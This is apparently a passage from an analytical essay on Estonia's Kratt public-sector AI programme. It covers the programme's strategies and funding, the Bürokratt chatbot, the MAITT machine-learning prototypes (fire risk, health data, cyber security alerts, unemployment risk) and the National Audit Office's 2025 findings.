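Three strategies followed. The first, for 2019–2021, had a budget of about €10 million. AI Watch's *Estonia* summarises that strategy's plans for the public sector, which included pilot projects, chief data officers, training in buying AI, and software components that agencies could share. The summary draws on the European inventory report that van Noordt co-wrote in 2022, so he studied the Kratt programme from outside and also worked on a project connected to it.

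The second strategy covered 2022–2023 and had about €20 million. The ministries of economic affairs, justice and education set out the third in *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026*, promising a total of at least €85 million for government, business, research and computing power. Estonia's state auditors put the figure for the same period at €60 million, of which €12 million is for creating AI systems and the rest for supporting work.

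It is hard to check whether the earlier strategies achieved their aims. The auditors, who finished their work in December 2024, found that the economics ministry had prepared no reports on how it had carried out the strategies. According to *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, the second strategy has been evaluated, but the results are not public.

### Bürokratt

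The best-known kratt is Bürokratt, which began as an idea in the taskforce's report. The taskforce wanted agencies to have their own chatbots, linked so that one could hand a conversation to another and people could settle their business in one go. It preferred ten linked chatbots to a single large one because the others would keep working if one broke down. Eventually, each person would have a virtual assistant that dealt with bureaucracy for them, within limits they had agreed to.

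Linking the chatbots is a sensible answer to van Noordt and Misuraca's objection to giving every agency its own, but it doesn't speed up the procedures behind them.

So far Bürokratt has mainly been a chatbot that agencies add to their websites. Eight organisations used it at the end of 2023. By the time of the auditors' overview, ten did, including the tax and police authorities, and the state had spent more than €6 million on development. That is over €600,000 per organisation, but most of the money presumably went on a shared system, so the figure should fall if more organisations join. The quality of its answers depends heavily on how much work each organisation puts into training its chatbot. The three ministries reported strong interest from agencies, but said that generative AI had greatly raised expectations of what Bürokratt should be able to do.

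### MAITT and its prototypes

MAITT is an Estonian abbreviation for services supported by machine learning and AI. The project ran from October 2019 to February 2022, with European funding provided through the Estonian Research Council. Cybernetica's *MAITT* lists four partners: the University of Tartu, TalTech, and the companies STACC and Cybernetica. In 2019 the taskforce listed a research project with a budget of €805,260 among the measures already under way. This was almost certainly MAITT, although the taskforce expected at least five prototypes and MAITT produced four.

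*Programmi RITA tegevuse 1 projekti „Masinõppe ja AI toega teenused“ lõpparuanne*, the final report by Solvak, Vilo and colleagues, describes prototypes for unemployment, fire safety, health data and cyber security. Its 24 authors include Veiko Lember, Steven Nõmmik and Colin van Noordt, as well as computer scientists, lawyers and data analysts. The report doesn't credit chapters to individuals.

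The fire model predicted which square kilometres of Estonia would have a fire. In a test on data from 2020, the best version found 90% of the squares where fires broke out, and 85% of its warnings were correct. The team also hoped to learn whether the Rescue Board's home safety visits prevented fires, but fires followed only about 40 of some 50,000 visits, too few to show a pattern.

The researchers on the fire project could add personal data from Statistics Estonia, such as education and employment, because the law allows its use for research. However, the Data Protection Inspectorate told them that the Rescue Board could not use the same data in its daily work. This restriction mattered little here because the sensitive data hardly improved the predictions, but a model for another service might not work without such data.

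For health, the team converted Estonian medical records into an international standard format so that researchers could quickly test algorithms from other countries on them. Some algorithms worked well, but the Estonian data were not good enough for others. Software that helps with treatment also falls under strict rules for medical devices, and Estonian health bodies seemed to prefer finished products for which an outside manufacturer was liable.

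The cyber security prototype sorted warnings about suspicious network traffic. TalTech's monitoring software produces up to a million warnings a day, far more than anyone can read. The team trained models on about 16,000 warnings that a specialist had labelled, and the best model classified 97% correctly in a test on data from two months later. The same model did badly on Cybernetica's network, but a new model trained on Cybernetica's warnings gave very good results.

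This matters for the Kratt programme because it relies on agencies sharing components. An agency can borrow the method, but it may still need its own examples and someone to label them. The taskforce had expected agencies to train shared components on their own data. By the third strategy the programme had more than 60 components, but the ministries admitted that the components became outdated quickly and that only a few were easy to reuse.

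### A prediction that a caseworker can use

The unemployment prototype was for the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund, which offers retraining to people who have a job but may lose it. The Fund has detailed records of people who are unemployed, but it usually learns about those at risk only when they ask for help. People with little education are the least likely to ask.

The researchers used 24.5 million monthly records covering the whole working-age population from 2015 to 2018. The records included age, sex, mother tongue, county, education, earnings, past jobs and the employer's industry. One set of models predicted whether an employed person would spend more than 180 of the next 360 days registered as unemployed.

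Given one worker who will go on to be unemployed for that long and another who won't, the team's chosen models would give the first the higher risk score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex method reached 76%, but the team preferred the simpler one because it was easier to explain and they could take it out of Statistics Estonia's secure system without any risk of releasing personal data. Solvak and colleagues describe the accuracy of the project's models as high or very high, which seems generous here. A score like this could help the Fund decide which groups to tell about retraining, but it is a weak basis for judging one person.

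Caseworkers also need more than accurate predictions. The researchers point out that traits nobody can change may help predict unemployment but offer little guidance on how to prevent it, while a caseworker can do something about a missing skill.

Two women can have the same risk score for different reasons. One scores high mainly because she is 59 and has been unemployed before, the other mainly because she has no vocational qualification. The predictions may be equally accurate, but the caseworker can offer the second woman a course, while she can't change the first woman's age or past. Adding more fixed traits to the model might make both scores more accurate without giving the caseworker anything new to do.

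The registers the team used recorded people's level of education but apparently not their specific skills. The model could therefore show that someone had little schooling, but a caseworker would have to talk to her to find out that she needed to learn a particular computer program. A conversation might also reveal an illness or addiction missing from the model's data, and the researchers want caseworkers to feel free to overrule the score in such cases.

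Even if people without a qualification lose their jobs more often, the cause may be something else, and then a course won't help much. The prototype therefore compared people who had taken the Fund's training with similar people who had not, to estimate the training's effect on employment and income. Few of the AI projects in the European studies included a comparison like this.

### What the interviews found

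Chapter 5 of the MAITT report covers effects on the public sector, the Nurkse researchers' own field. It draws on six interviews with ten people: six developers and only four representatives of the client organisations. The chapter mostly combines their answers, so it is often unclear which views came from officials.

The interviewees had few effects to describe because, according to the chapter, none of the four projects had reached the implementation stage. However, TalTech's own security centre had been using one of the cyber security algorithms for more than a year. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the projects went than of how AI affects a public body.

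Developers dominated the work and usually had the clearest idea of what the finished system could do. The client could work out what the system would mean for its own organisation in only one of the four projects. In another, the client's representatives understood the system but few of their colleagues did. The other two had no clear client.

The people who would have to use the systems had hardly taken part. The chapter suggests that cyber security staff might not want to label warnings as part of their job, and that the Unemployment Insurance Fund's staff might disagree with the factors behind a risk score. Frontline staff are also answerable for what happens to a client, so they are more wary of a model they don't understand. Some people may be uncomfortable using sensitive personal data to score others, even where the law allows it.

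Solvak and colleagues conclude that a model brings benefits only if the agency changes what it does in response. Their 18 recommendations include training for the staff who will use the predictions, a way for them to give feedback, and more data scientists to keep models accurate. This agrees with van Noordt's later work on AI capability, but he co-wrote both, so the two are not independent. Four client representatives are also a weak basis for conclusions about the Estonian state.

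Nõmmik returned to Estonian agencies' problems with AI in his 2025 book chapter. His thesis on shared digital projects deals with a difficulty that also arose in MAITT, where the unemployment model needed data from the tax authority, the population register and several other sources. In 2022, van Noordt supervised a master's thesis on Estonian civil servants' views of AI. His three-country survey with Masso and Kaun also matters for the programme, because a system that suits an agency can still offend the people it serves.

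### What the auditors found

The best independent check on the programme is the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations*, published in May 2025. The government's public list had more than 130 AI solutions. The auditors surveyed 58 organisations, and 48 replied. Twenty of these had created AI systems, and together they had fewer than 30 in active use.

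This doesn't mean that 100 systems had failed, because the list covers 53 organisations and not all of them were in the survey. But nobody had updated the list for two or three years, it included systems that agencies had stopped using, and several specialists doubted that everything on it was AI. The auditors concluded that most solutions were still being tested and did not yet bring significant savings, better services or faster decisions.

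Poor data was the most common obstacle. Of the 20 organisations that had created AI systems, 80% named it, compared with 65% for cost and 60% for a lack of technical knowledge. MAITT's researchers had praised Estonia's data, but mainly because the country has so many registers and they are easy to link. A register that covers the whole population can still be full of mistakes, or of doctors' free-text notes that software struggles to read.

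The auditors also asked why planned systems had never reached development. Seven organisations blamed a lack of money and competence, two mentioned sensitive data, and two said the model was too imprecise or attempts to build it had failed. The numbers are small, but they fit van Noordt's argument that good data is not enough. The auditors' account of funding also fits this argument. EU grants often pay for a first version but usually can't pay for maintenance, and many systems on the government's list had fallen out of use.

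Meanwhile, staff at 35 of the 48 organisations were using ChatGPT or had used it, and 17 organisations named Microsoft's Copilot. Of the 41 that used ready-made foreign AI tools, 33 had no internal rules on using them safely. MAITT offers little guidance on this because it studied systems built for one agency and one task, and it ended before ChatGPT came out.

### The government's case and the 2026 targets

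The three ministries argue that AI lets the state provide a better service with the same resources, or the same service with fewer. They can also point to progress, from four AI projects in four public bodies by 2018 to about 130 projects in at least 60 organisations five years later. Agencies can now get money for AI and advice on planning and buying it.

The ministries also admit to weaknesses, many of them similar to those in the Nurkse research. They write that agencies duplicate one another's work, that funding for maintenance is not always secure, and that staff run AI projects on top of their normal duties, sometimes at night. They add that agencies build things because they are easy to build, even when they make little difference.

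The third strategy runs until 31 December 2026. By then, the ministries want 300 AI solutions in the public sector, 85 organisations that have adopted AI, and 100 organisations using Bürokratt. The Bürokratt target looks very ambitious, since only ten organisations were using it by the time of the audit, up from eight. The target of 300 may be easier to reach, but it will be a weaker measure of progress because its starting point of 130 is the number of projects agencies had carried out, including some they had since abandoned. The total could therefore rise while the number of working systems fell.

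The National Audit Office has also contributed its findings to a joint audit with other European audit institutions, due for completion in early 2026. Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs took over responsibility for AI in January 2025.

### Has the research changed policy?

The research can't have shaped the first Kratt strategy much, because MAITT began after the strategy was written and van Noordt published most of his work even later. The 2019 expert group included two of MAITT's other authors, the computer scientists Tanel Tammet of TalTech and Jaak Vilo of the University of Tartu, but not Lember, Nõmmik or van Noordt.

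Influence is more likely in the third strategy, which includes training for at least 500 public-sector managers and staff a year and yearly reviews of data-science skills in at least ten agencies. Both measures are close to what MAITT recommended. But the ministries don't mention MAITT in their chapter on the public sector, and training was already part of the first strategy. The National Audit Office doesn't cite the project either, and it mentions TalTech only for its speech-recognition tools. Officials may have read the research or heard about it from colleagues without saying so, and the economics ministry would have known of a project that served its own goals. To show that the research made a difference, someone would need to find a decision that officials changed because of it.
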